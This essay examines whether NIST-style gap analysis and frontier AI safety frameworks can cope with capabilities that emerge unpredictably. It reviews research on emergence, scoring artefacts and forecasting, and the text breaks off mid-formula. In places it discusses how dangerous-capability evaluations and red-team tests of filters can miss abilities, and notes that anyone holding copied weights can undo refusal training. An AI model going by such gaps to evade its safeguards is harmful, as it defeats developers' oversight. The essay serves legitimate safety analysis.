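# Can Gap Analysis Against a Target Risk Posture Handle AI Capabilities That Emerge Unpredictably?

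## What is gap analysis against a target risk posture, and what does it assume?

Gap analysis is a planning method in which an organisation describes the state it wants to be in and its current state, then plans the work needed to close the gap. In risk management, the desired state is called a target risk posture, the set of safeguards, practices and risk levels the organisation has decided it should have. For example, a hospital might decide that every patient record should be on an encrypted disk, find that a fifth of the records are not, and give someone a budget and a deadline to fix this.

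The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's agency for measurement and technical standards, brought the method to artificial intelligence (AI). On 26 January 2023 it published the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Gap analysis is harder to apply to AI than to the hospital's disks. The hospital knows how a disk can fail, can count its disks, and can rely on that count next month. A developer training a new AI model may not know in advance what the model will be able to do, and may find out late. Whether that ruins the plan depends on the kind of surprise and on which part of the method it affects.

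### Profiles, gaps and action plans

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each function has categories, which are split into subcategories. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the subcategories are the outcomes an organisation is trying to achieve. Under one subcategory of "measure", for instance, the organisation monitors how its AI system behaves once people are using it.

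Gap analysis compares two descriptions of these outcomes. In NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023), a chapter of the framework, a Current Profile describes how an organisation manages AI now and the related risks. A Target Profile describes the outcomes it needs to meet its risk management goals. Comparing the two "likely reveals gaps". The organisation then writes action plans for the gaps, ranks them according to its own needs, and estimates the staff and money each will take. NIST prescribes no format for this, but CSET's *NIST AI RMF Profile Template* provides one. It also advises organisations to decide who may sign off a task, who may accept a risk, and how often to update the profile or which test results should trigger an update.

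A profile describes what the organisation does and need not describe what the AI model can do. The organisation considers the model's abilities earlier, when choosing its target.

The procedure is older than the AI framework. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Version 1.0* (2014) describes it in nearly the same sentences, though the wording that the comparison "may reveal gaps" is slightly more tentative than in the AI version nine years later. While NIST was still drafting the AI framework, Cherilyn Pascoe, who led NIST's cybersecurity framework programme, explained the new profiles at a workshop. The slides, Pascoe (2022), *Exactly What Is An AI RMF Profile?*, present the AI definitions alongside cybersecurity profiles for the electricity grid and the financial sector.

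The 2014 text also lists, in order, the steps that the short AI chapter leaves out. An organisation chooses its scope, identifies its systems and the threats to them, writes the Current Profile, assesses its risks, writes the Target Profile, determines the gaps, and acts. Because the risk assessment comes before the target, whatever the assessors overlook will be missing from the target too. In version 2.0 of the cybersecurity framework, NIST (2024) reduced the seven steps to five, began to use the term "posture" for both current and target, and told organisations to repeat the cycle as often as they need.

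NIST is revising its *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), which it describes as a "living document". NIST reports on the framework's web page that the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction concerns subject matter and does not change the comparison of current and target profiles.

### A worked example

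The best guide to the layout of a profile is a cybersecurity quick-start guide from NIST (2024). It includes a sample row on configuration management, which means keeping computers on agreed settings. The fictional organisation follows its settings on only some systems, rates itself 3 out of 5, and marks the item high priority. Each entry in the action plan that follows should list an action, a priority, an owner, a deadline and resources.

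Suppose a company sells access to a chatbot and worries that someone will use it to make a biological weapon. It has chosen three safeguards. One concerns the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, without the company's protections.

| Target safeguard | Present state | Rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks requests for help with dangerous pathogens | Working; staff check it monthly | 5 of 5 | None |
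| Staff review suspicious accounts within 24 hours | Working; a typical review takes nine hours | 5 of 5 | None |
| At most ten employees can copy the weights, each with a colleague's approval | Sixty employees can copy them, with no approval | 2 of 5 | Access to the weights |

The company makes its head of security responsible for closing the gap, gives the work high priority, assigns two engineers and sets a twelve-week deadline. At the deadline, it rates itself again. If the work went well, all three rows are rated 5 of 5 and the posture matches the target.

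No row records how much the model knows about biology. The company chose these safeguards based on an assumption about that, perhaps that the model was a little better than a textbook. If the model is actually as useful as a trained virologist, the three safeguards may be far too weak, but all three rows will still read 5 of 5.

### How developers train and test a model

A language model starts as a network of weights with more or less random values. In pretraining, the developer runs a vast amount of text through the network and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. Developers usually track progress with pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. The model learns whatever helps it predict, which can include chemistry and computer programming, even though no one set out to teach it either. A developer can therefore see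 the loss falling and still not know which practical tasks the finished model will be able to do.

Fine-tuning then trains the existing model further on a smaller set of examples or tasks. Developers use it to make a model hold a conversation, write software or refuse harmful requests. Some customers also fine-tune models for their own purposes, and anyone who has the weights can do so.

In this field, a capability is something a model can do when it is competently prompted, equipped or trained to do it, whether or not it normally does so. A chatbot that declines to discuss nerve agents may still be able to explain them. In their tests, called evaluations or "evals", testers therefore try to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools and training, a process known as elicitation.

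Researchers usually can't test for a catastrophic capability directly. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the early ideas for such policies in 2023, describes the substitutes in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), using the example of a model that might coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give determined amateurs basic equipment and the model, give a control group everything but the model, and compare how many in each group succeeded. Researchers can instead have volunteers attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in, but this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat, learn where novices get stuck, and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. Or they can simply ask the model chemistry and biology questions,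 which was the most common kind of test in 2024.

At best, these tests can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, not that it has one. A model that does badly on questions easier than the real task probably cannot do the real task, but one that does well may be dangerous or may have memorised similar questions from its training text. Even a low score depends on the testers, because the model might have succeeded with better prompting, different fine-tuning or more tools.

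### A target that rises with the model

The largest AI developers use a conditional form of gap analysis in the frontier safety frameworks they publish. These policies link the capabilities of their most advanced models to the safeguards those models must have. A capability threshold is the level of a named capability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper describes the general form as an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and will delay release or further development if it needs time to do so. In his example, X is the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give the actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Y requires the developer to offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and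 to store it only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain the weights.

Let S be the safeguards in place and T the target. In ordinary gap analysis, T is fixed until the next revision, and the gap is whatever T contains that S lacks. In a frontier safety framework, the target depends on the model's capability, c, and T(c) becomes stricter whenever c passes a threshold. The developer cannot observe c and has only a test result, m, from a particular day, so it works on the gap between T(m) and S. The gap that matters for safety is the one between T(c) and S. The two gaps are the same if m equals c, and much of the trouble with unpredictable capabilities comes from cases where m and c differ.

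The conditional form contains no date, which seems to suit it to uncertainty. Karnofsky sees an advantage in this, because people who expect dangerous models soon and people who doubt they will ever come can accept the same commitment. The doubters would expect it to require little more than some testing. But Y takes time to build, so his action plan still depends on a forecast. The developer estimates that models with the capability will arrive "in N years" and staffs its teams to be ready by then.

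Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023 and eleven other companies followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. METR, the non-profit that introduced the idea of such frameworks, compared the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine have capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. The dangers they cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, raises the target in two steps. A model that reaches the "High" level for biology, where it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, must have strong safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, where a model could enable an expert to develop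 a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans to release anything.

Some regulation now includes part of this logic. METR quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers how they define and assess such thresholds. It also quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. With that tier, a developer still has a higher threshold to measure the model against, at least for the risks it has identified.

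### The five assumptions

Both forms of the method work only if the organisation can list the relevant risks, measure its present state, and close the gap in time. The measurement must also stay accurate long enough to act on, and someone must act on it.

Gap analysis first needs a list of dangers, since nobody sets a target for a danger that nobody has thought of. NIST acknowledged this in 2014 when it described an organisation that already achieves its chosen outcomes as managing cybersecurity "commensurate with the known risk". NIST also says that users may add their own outcomes, and that they should look out for emerging risks and allow for "anticipated changes", such as new technology, in the Target Profile. These measures help with dangers that somebody anticipates. Google DeepMind, in the passage that METR quotes, likewise derives its thresholds from "the main foreseeable paths" to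 severe harm. If a danger is missing from the list, the analysis shows no gap for it, so the result is reassuring even though the analysis has failed.

Measurement is easier in cybersecurity, where an auditor can often log in to a server and check its settings. An AI developer has to measure two harder things, the model's capability and the strength of its safeguards. Testers conclude that a capability is absent when they fail to bring it out, and that a filter is good enough when a "red team", a group whose job is to get round it, fails to do so. More skilful people, or the same people with another month, might have succeeded.

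An accurate measurement can also become outdated. NIST's answer is to measure again, and its quick-start guide allows a new risk assessment at any time and at any step. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison address when or how often the developer tests, typically before release, during training and after release. Repeated testing is enough if the model, and what people know how to do with it, change little between rounds.

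Setting a deadline is also harder for some safeguards than for others. Twelve weeks is a reasonable guess for restricting access to a set of files, which is ordinary engineering, but some safeguards are research problems. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably, without refusing nearly everything, was an open problem with no guarantee of a solution on any particular schedule. Developers can leave a buffer by raising the alarm when a capability seems near, before it is clearly present. They can also stop training the model, an option the hospital lacks because it cannot stop its disks from ageing. But delay works only while the developer controls the model. A developer cannot recall weights that it has published or that a thief has copied, and anyone who holds them can undo the model's training to refuse.

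Relying on delay also means relying more on the last assumption, that someone will act. An action plan names an owner and a deadline, but the NIST framework is voluntary, and CSET's template has a place for the person entitled to accept a risk and leave it as it is. Frontier safety frameworks were an attempt to make inaction harder. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a later account of what he and METR had in mind in 2023, gives the first goal as creating "forcing functions", rules that would push developers to build safeguards urgently because they could not proceed without them. But a company can rewrite its own rules. Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of its policy in February, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. GovAI's analysts, reviewing the February change, thought it better on balance to be honest about constraints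 than to keep commitments that a company would not follow in practice. They may well be right, but their view also implies that a written commitment is weak evidence of what a developer will do when the commitment becomes hard to keep.

### Four kinds of surprise

"Unpredictable" can describe several kinds of events, which challenge different assumptions. Suppose the chatbot company from the earlier example has set a threshold for help with biological weapons, expects to reach it in a year, and has begun its twelve weeks of work on the weights.

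A listed capability may arrive early, as when the company's next model reaches the threshold in week five. The company had listed the danger and its tests caught it, so only the expected date was wrong. This mainly threatens the assumption that the company can close the gap in time. If the model is still on the company's own servers, and the company is willing, it can hold the model back for seven weeks and finish closing the gap.

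A capability may also jump in level, so that one model scores far below the company's alarm threshold and the next scores beyond the point of danger. A jump could come in exactly the month the company had forecast and still give no warning, whereas an early arrival can be gradual, with each test showing it closer. A jump breaks the assumption that the last measurement stays true until the next one. It also removes the time to close the gap, which the buffer between the alarm threshold and the point of danger was supposed to provide.

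An unlisted capability is a dangerous one for which the framework in use has no threshold. It violates the assumption that the organisation can list the relevant risks, and usually the assumption that it can measure them, since few people build a test for something they have not thought of. Whether a capability is unlisted depends on the framework. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, while the versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks from that date have no such category. A model that suddenly became very good at manipulating people would have crossed a threshold in Google DeepMind's framework, but the other two would have had no threshold for it.

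The last kind is a change after assessment. Suppose a company tests its model in March and releases it. In June a customer fine-tunes it on laboratory protocols, or connects it to specialist software, and it can now do something it could not do in March. The March result was correct at the time but no longer holds, which challenges the assumption that a measurement stays true long enough to act on. This case is easy to confuse with one in which a user finds a better way of asking, and nothing about the model or its equipment has changed. In that case the March result was already too low when the testers recorded it, so the measurement itself was wrong.

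All four make acting more expensive, though none directly affects whether someone will act. A developer with a year's notice of a capability can hire people and build safeguards while the model is still in training. A developer that learns of it from a finished model, or from a customer, has mostly expensive choices left. It can hold back a product it has already paid for, withdraw one that people are using, or continue without closing the gap.

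## Do new capabilities appear suddenly as models grow?

How much sudden jumps in capability threaten a developer's plan depends on how often they happen and whether anything measurable changes beforehand. Researchers have argued about both since 2022. The evidence now suggests that some of the early jumps came from how researchers scored the tests and others did not, though the most careful experiments used small models and harmless skills.

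### The first reports of jumps

Developers improve language models largely by scaling them up, using more training text, more computing power and more weights (also called parameters). As scale increases over several orders of magnitude, pretraining loss falls along a nearly straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that particular skills can improve much less regularly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion version got 8% right, and the 175-billion version got 80% right. Gopher, a DeepMind model, showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored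 under 30%, and the 280-billion version scored 60%.

Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than the conditions on a particular day. Pretraining loss is an average over everything a model might write, and three-digit addition is a tiny part of that. They gave harmless examples but warned that harmful abilities could appear in the same way and be hard to anticipate.

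They also showed how an ability can grow without anyone looking for it. They asked language models to predict whether defendants in Florida would reoffend, a task that people did not normally use such models for and that ordinary benchmarks did not test. Accuracy rose with size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an algorithm for scoring defendants' risk.

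Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) gave the phenomenon its usual definition. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. On a graph of score against model size, the score stays near chance up to some size and then rises well above chance.

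One of their examples, the Word in Context test, shows the risk of explaining failures too quickly. It tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance in the standard setup. Its developers suspected the model's design and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM then passed the test at 540 billion parameters without that change, so the developers' explanation was plausible but wrong.

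The model size at which an ability appears can also vary. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance while GPT-3, nearly three times as large, did not. They thought better training data might be one reason. A company that relies on model size alone to warn of new capabilities could therefore miss one that appears in a smaller, better-trained model.

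### What counts as emergence

The definition combines sharpness and unpredictability, but a change can have one without the other. Water, for example, boils suddenly but at a known temperature. A developer with a twelve-week plan can handle a sharp change much more easily if it knows when the change will come.

Some researchers want a stricter definition of emergence. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell think a graph of scores is not enough to tell whether an ability is emergent. They also require a mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour more simply than a list of the network's weights would. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also thinks that arguments about metrics miss what emergence is. He sees it as a property of complex nonlinear systems in general.

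These definitions may be better for science, but they matter less for risk planning, because a model that can write a working computer exploit is just as dangerous whether or not anyone has found the mechanism behind that ability. A planner mainly needs to know whether the ability will arrive abruptly and whether any warning signs will come first.

### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had produced many of the jumps themselves by choosing harsh metrics. The argument concerns tokens, the fragments of text that a model predicts one at a time. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows. The probability p that a given token is correct then rises smoothly too. In their illustration,

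p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

where c and α are constants and α is negative. Now suppose an answer has L tokens and earns credit only if every one is right. If errors are independent, the chance of earning credit is

p^L.

Raising a number below one to a high power has a dramatic effect. For an answer of 20 tokens, the figures are as follows.

| Chance that each token is right | Wrong tokens in an average answer | Chance that the whole answer is right |
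|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily down the table, while the share of answers that are perfect rises from almost none to most.

Small tests make this worse. At 0.80 per token, the true success rate is a little over 1%, so a model has about a three in ten chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. At 0.70, the true rate is 0.08%, and the model would get every question wrong more than nine times out of ten. The researcher may conclude that the model cannot do the task, when it does occasionally succeed. A lack of intermediate model sizes adds to the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues could query only four versions of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so even a gradual rise between those two would look like a step.

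Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. A model usually gets a point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. The correct option's probability can rise steadily over several model generations without earning a point, until it exceeds that of every other option. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case. If a hidden score rises gradually with the logarithm of scale, and a model passes whenever the score exceeds a threshold, the reported result jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, though the hidden score is continuous.

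The assumption of independent errors is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, so the effect is probably smaller than the table suggests. Errors often cluster because a model that misunderstands a question will get many tokens wrong. In the extreme case, where a model gets either every token right or every token wrong, its accuracy on whole answers equals its accuracy on single tokens, and the scoring creates no distortion.

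Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the idea on two arithmetic tasks. GPT-3's performance seemed to jump as the models grew when they scored whole answers, but it improved gradually when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models beat chance. They then examined the emergent abilities that researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image models, for example by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a set correctly.

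Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They checked six BIG-Bench tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers improved at model sizes where the ordinary scores were still flat. They considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because it did not let them predict the size at which the scores would start to rise.

Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some of the reported emergent abilities were mirages. In their paper's limitations section, they write that none of their results should be taken to show that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, drew a stronger and more reassuring conclusion from the mirage argument under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable".

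### Jumps that survive a gentler metric

Berti and colleagues object, among other things, that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, so a model that answers 2724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. This objection is fair if the aim is to measure how useful the model is. It is weaker if the aim is to get warning of a new capability, since a model that gets three of the four digits right is probably closer to adding correctly than one that produces nonsense.

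They also object to a graph on which Schaeffer and colleagues plotted accuracy on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look like a gentle slope. Anyone using the model would notice a large change. Both sides again have a point, since a large change may still be predictable.

Jumps that remain under continuous metrics are a more serious problem for the mirage argument. The survey describes work by Du and colleagues (2024), who trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them throughout training. On MMLU and a Chinese exam called C-Eval, scores stayed near chance until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, then rose abruptly. The jump also appeared under the Brier score, a continuous metric that gives partial credit according to the probability a model assigns to the correct option. In the analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues, using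 the Brier score had removed the jumps seen in LaMDA, a Google model family.

Gu and colleagues (2025), also in the survey, trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. Below a certain share of biographies, a model memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The researchers found sharp transitions in the loss itself as model size or the share of biographies changed. The mirage argument assumes that loss falls smoothly, but it may fall smoothly over all text and still drop suddenly for one kind of knowledge.

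Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two sets of public results, covering 1,186 and 4,569 models. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, which suggests smooth progress. But the analysis pooled models from many developers. If each family of models jumped at a different size, the average would still rise gradually, so a developer can infer little from this result about its own next model.

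*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported cases. Researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations. They do not yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the mechanism.

### How often scores follow a trend

Even if true jumps are rare, a planner can extrapolate performance only if it follows a trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often it does, using results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 downstream tasks. For 18 of the tasks (39%), performance followed a straight line after a simple mathematical transformation of the loss.

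The other 28 tasks were irregular in different ways. On some, models got worse as their loss improved, which Lourie and colleagues call inverse scaling. On others, the score changed direction, varied widely around its trend, or showed no trend. The rest showed breakthroughs, where the score followed an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate from its flat early part.

Only the breakthroughs resemble emergence, so the study did not find jumps on 61% of tasks. But the other patterns can also mislead developers. If a score falls before it rises, a developer who tests only small models may conclude that a capability is fading. A noisy score may set off a false alarm or hide a real rise until it is large.

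Small changes in the setup could also alter the trend. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure loss on some common text. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, models trained on one collection seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, than models trained on another. The order reversed when they measured the same models' loss on computer code.

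They then compared tasks that appeared in both the data from Gadre and colleagues and a separate project. CommonsenseQA showed a clean trend in the separate project but an uneven one in the data from Gadre and colleagues, who had used fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the separate project because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared over the wider range. MMLU scores rose in both, but the curves differed in shape and noise.

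There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the 39% figure. Lourie and colleagues reused data from two projects, which may share unnoticed biases. The models were also small; those in the second project had between 20 million and 1 billion parameters. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to "current practice" and think better techniques could make the trends more reliable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites a contrary result from Krajewski and colleagues, who found that accuracy often follows a simple power law in training compute under controlled conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that pretraining loss corresponds to capability across changes in scale and architecture if the pretraining data stays the same.

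These findings are compatible if trends are regular only when certain factors, such as training data, are held fixed. A researcher can hold them fixed in an experiment, but a company building its next model wants to improve the data as well as the size, so it changes a condition that made the trend reliable. The company also can't assume that models with equal loss have equal ability. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on practical tasks.

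### Luck in training

Most scaling graphs show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen if researchers trained many models at each size. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the training examples, so training the same model with a different seed produces a slightly different result.

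For some skills the difference was large. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. They did the same for counting, with 250 seeds. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models largely succeeding and others largely failing. With the same data and settings, the graph of performance against size could show a sudden jump or gradual improvement, depending on which seed they followed.

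Their explanation is that a larger model has a better chance of learning the skill. In the addition experiment, the share of runs that achieved at least 20% accuracy rose mostly smoothly with size, while the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. No run succeeded below a certain size, but that size was still well below the one at which most runs succeeded.

This account differs from both earlier positions. The jump is real for any single model, since that model either has the skill or lacks it, but the skill need not become available at a particular size. The metric doesn't explain the jump, because Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they rescored the addition models with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer.

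Training a larger language model from scratch hundreds of times would be too expensive, so the researchers started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random ones, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU data, most of the models scored close to zero. With 10%, one group scored near zero and another scored 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around or above chance. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with only 10% MMLU data.

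The loss on MMLU questions also showed a statistically significant split at 10%. Across the 80 runs, however, the loss on the training text was distributed smoothly around a single peak, so a developer watching only that loss would have seen no sign of two groups.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked when a capability appeared during training. They used Pythia, a set of models whose developers saved copies, called checkpoints, throughout training. Across ten seeds at each of five sizes, models learned to continue a repeated sequence at widely varying times, with larger models learning it earlier on average. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten did at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters.

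The change was abrupt even on a continuous measure, the probability that a model gave to the correct next token. This probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. For most of the 143,000-step run, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. A developer testing at ten evenly spaced points would probably see only the values before and after the jump.

Baherwani and colleagues also found a likely cause. The skill appeared when the model learned the attention patterns it needed. These patterns determine which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. When the researchers copied the patterns from a few attention heads, the components that compute them, into the previous checkpoint, that checkpoint reached most of the later performance. Apart from these patterns, the earlier model apparently already had most of what the skill required.

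For example, suppose a developer trains one model per generation, and the hypothetical chance that the model learns a dangerous skill is 10% in the first generation, 30% in the second, 60% in the third and 90% in the fourth. If the runs are independent, the skill first appears in the first generation with probability 10%, in the second with 27%, in the third with 38% and in the fourth with 23%, and there is a 2.5% chance that it appears in none of them. The underlying risk rises steadily, but the developer sees no sign of the skill until a model has a working version of it, and can't tell in advance which generation that will be. Finding no dangerous skill in one model would also be weak evidence that another model of the same size lacks it.

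Whether frontier models behave like this is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues used toy models and partly reinitialised ones with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the Qwen experiment largely measured whether a model learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Baherwani and colleagues used even smaller language models and very simple tasks. In both studies, the larger models usually succeeded more reliably. Luck may therefore matter very little for these skills at the frontier, or it may affect harder skills instead. Neither study tested this, and developers are unlikely to train a frontier model 80 times to test it.

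### When the harm is all-or-nothing

Suppose a cyberattack requires 20 steps, all of which must work. The earlier table also applies here if each token is treated as a step. A tester who records individual steps would see the model's success rate rise from 80% to 90% to 95%, while one who records only completed attacks would see 1%, 12% and 36%. The mirage argument is useful here because it identifies a measure, success on individual steps, that rises early enough to give warning.

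But the damage depends on completed attacks. An exploit either works or fails, and a network is no less safe if an intruder gets through only 19 of the 20 steps, so all-or-nothing scoring describes this kind of danger accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this by saying that the best metric depends on human preferences. Their argument makes some sharp changes easier to predict, but the changes are still sharp. A sensible plan would use the step-by-step score to decide when to start work and the number of completed attacks to judge how dangerous the model already is.

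Even an attacker who succeeds in only 1.2% of attempts has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Computer attacks are often easy to repeat and check, so a model could be dangerous while its benchmark score is still close to zero. This is less true of biological weapons, because each attempt takes time, materials and laboratory work.

The curve also depends on the user's skill. If each step has a 95% chance of being correct, a novice who follows the model's instructions completes all 20 steps 36% of the time. An expert who can spot and repair one bad step succeeds about 74% of the time. Experts would therefore benefit from the model earlier than novices, and a test designed around novices could miss that.

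Step-by-step scores give a warning only if every necessary step improves gradually. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model succeeds 99% of the time on each of the first 19 but always fails the last. Its average score per step is 94%, which would suggest a success rate of about 29% on the whole task if all the steps were equally hard, but its actual success rate is zero. If the next model learns the missing step to the same standard, the rate jumps to 82%. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a related hypothesis from Michaud and colleagues, that language modelling may consist of discrete skills and that some tasks need a particular combination of them. A tester should therefore record each step separately and focus most on the one with the lowest score.

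All of this assumes that somebody has identified the attack and knows its steps, so partial credit is no help with an unlisted capability.

### From benchmarks to dangerous capabilities

The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring applies beyond ordinary benchmarks to any task with several necessary steps. The effect should be stronger for long tasks than for short ones. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 5-step task 77% of the time and a 50-step task 8% of the time. Many dangerous tasks are long, so success rates on them may change more abruptly than scores on short exam questions. Broad tests of knowledge can instead hide jumps in individual skills, because the average over many questions can still rise gradually.

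The rates found in these studies are a poor guide to how predictably dangerous capabilities will emerge. Lourie and colleagues found predictable trends on 39% of the tasks they examined, but those were mostly standard tests of reading, reasoning and common sense, so the figure doesn't estimate the chance that skill at hacking or virology will follow a trend. Most of the studies also varied model size or pretraining, while developers now add a great deal of ability after pretraining, through fine-tuning and tools. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* notes that researchers had not tested earlier scaling methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming, which are much closer to the worrying capabilities than three-digit addition is.

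Experience with recent frontier models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, is more relevant, though no one can tell from a single model how often jumps occur. The benchmark studies still give developers reason to look for a measure of each listed danger that changes gradually, using enough questions to detect rare successes and enough checkpoints to see when they begin. A developer that has not yet seen that measure rise ahead of the capability in several models should not count on a warning when it sets its deadline.

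## Can a new capability be forecast early enough to prepare for it?

The chatbot company from the earlier example needs twelve weeks to restrict access to its model's weights. A useful forecast has to identify the capability, say when it will arrive, and reach the company at least twelve weeks before then. Many forecasts do only part of this. A prediction that models will be much better at biology in two years gives plenty of notice but is too vague to guide the choice of safeguards. An alarm that goes off during training may identify the exact skill but leave only days to prepare.

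Forecasts are also hard to turn into dates. Most technical methods predict when a capability will arrive in terms of compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), pretraining loss, or training steps. The company plans in weeks, so somebody has to convert the forecast, and the conversion depends on how fast the company will move.

### Extending a trend

Researchers can forecast pretraining loss well. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the formula that most of them use:

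L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to small training runs, including e, the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. A developer can then use the formula to calculate a large model's loss before training it.

Predicting performance on a particular task from loss is much less reliable, as the 39% figure from Lourie and colleagues suggests. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reports that average error over many tasks was predictable, but predictions for individual tasks were noisier. Fitting a law for task error also took more compute than fitting one for loss. An average is of little use to the chatbot company, which can already assume that its next model will be better in general and needs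 to know how capable it will be in virology.

Extrapolation works best on tasks that models have already begun to do. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI has forecast performance on such tasks across a thousandfold increase in compute. If every existing model scores at chance, however, there is no trend to extrapolate, and the scores are equally consistent with models mastering the task next year and with their never mastering it.

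*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* takes a different approach and estimates the best score that developers can get from a given amount of pretraining compute. The researchers gathered results for about 5,000 existing models and tested another 2,000 themselves, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they drew a curve that 98% of models should fall below:

q(z) = y₀ + H · σ(a + βz)

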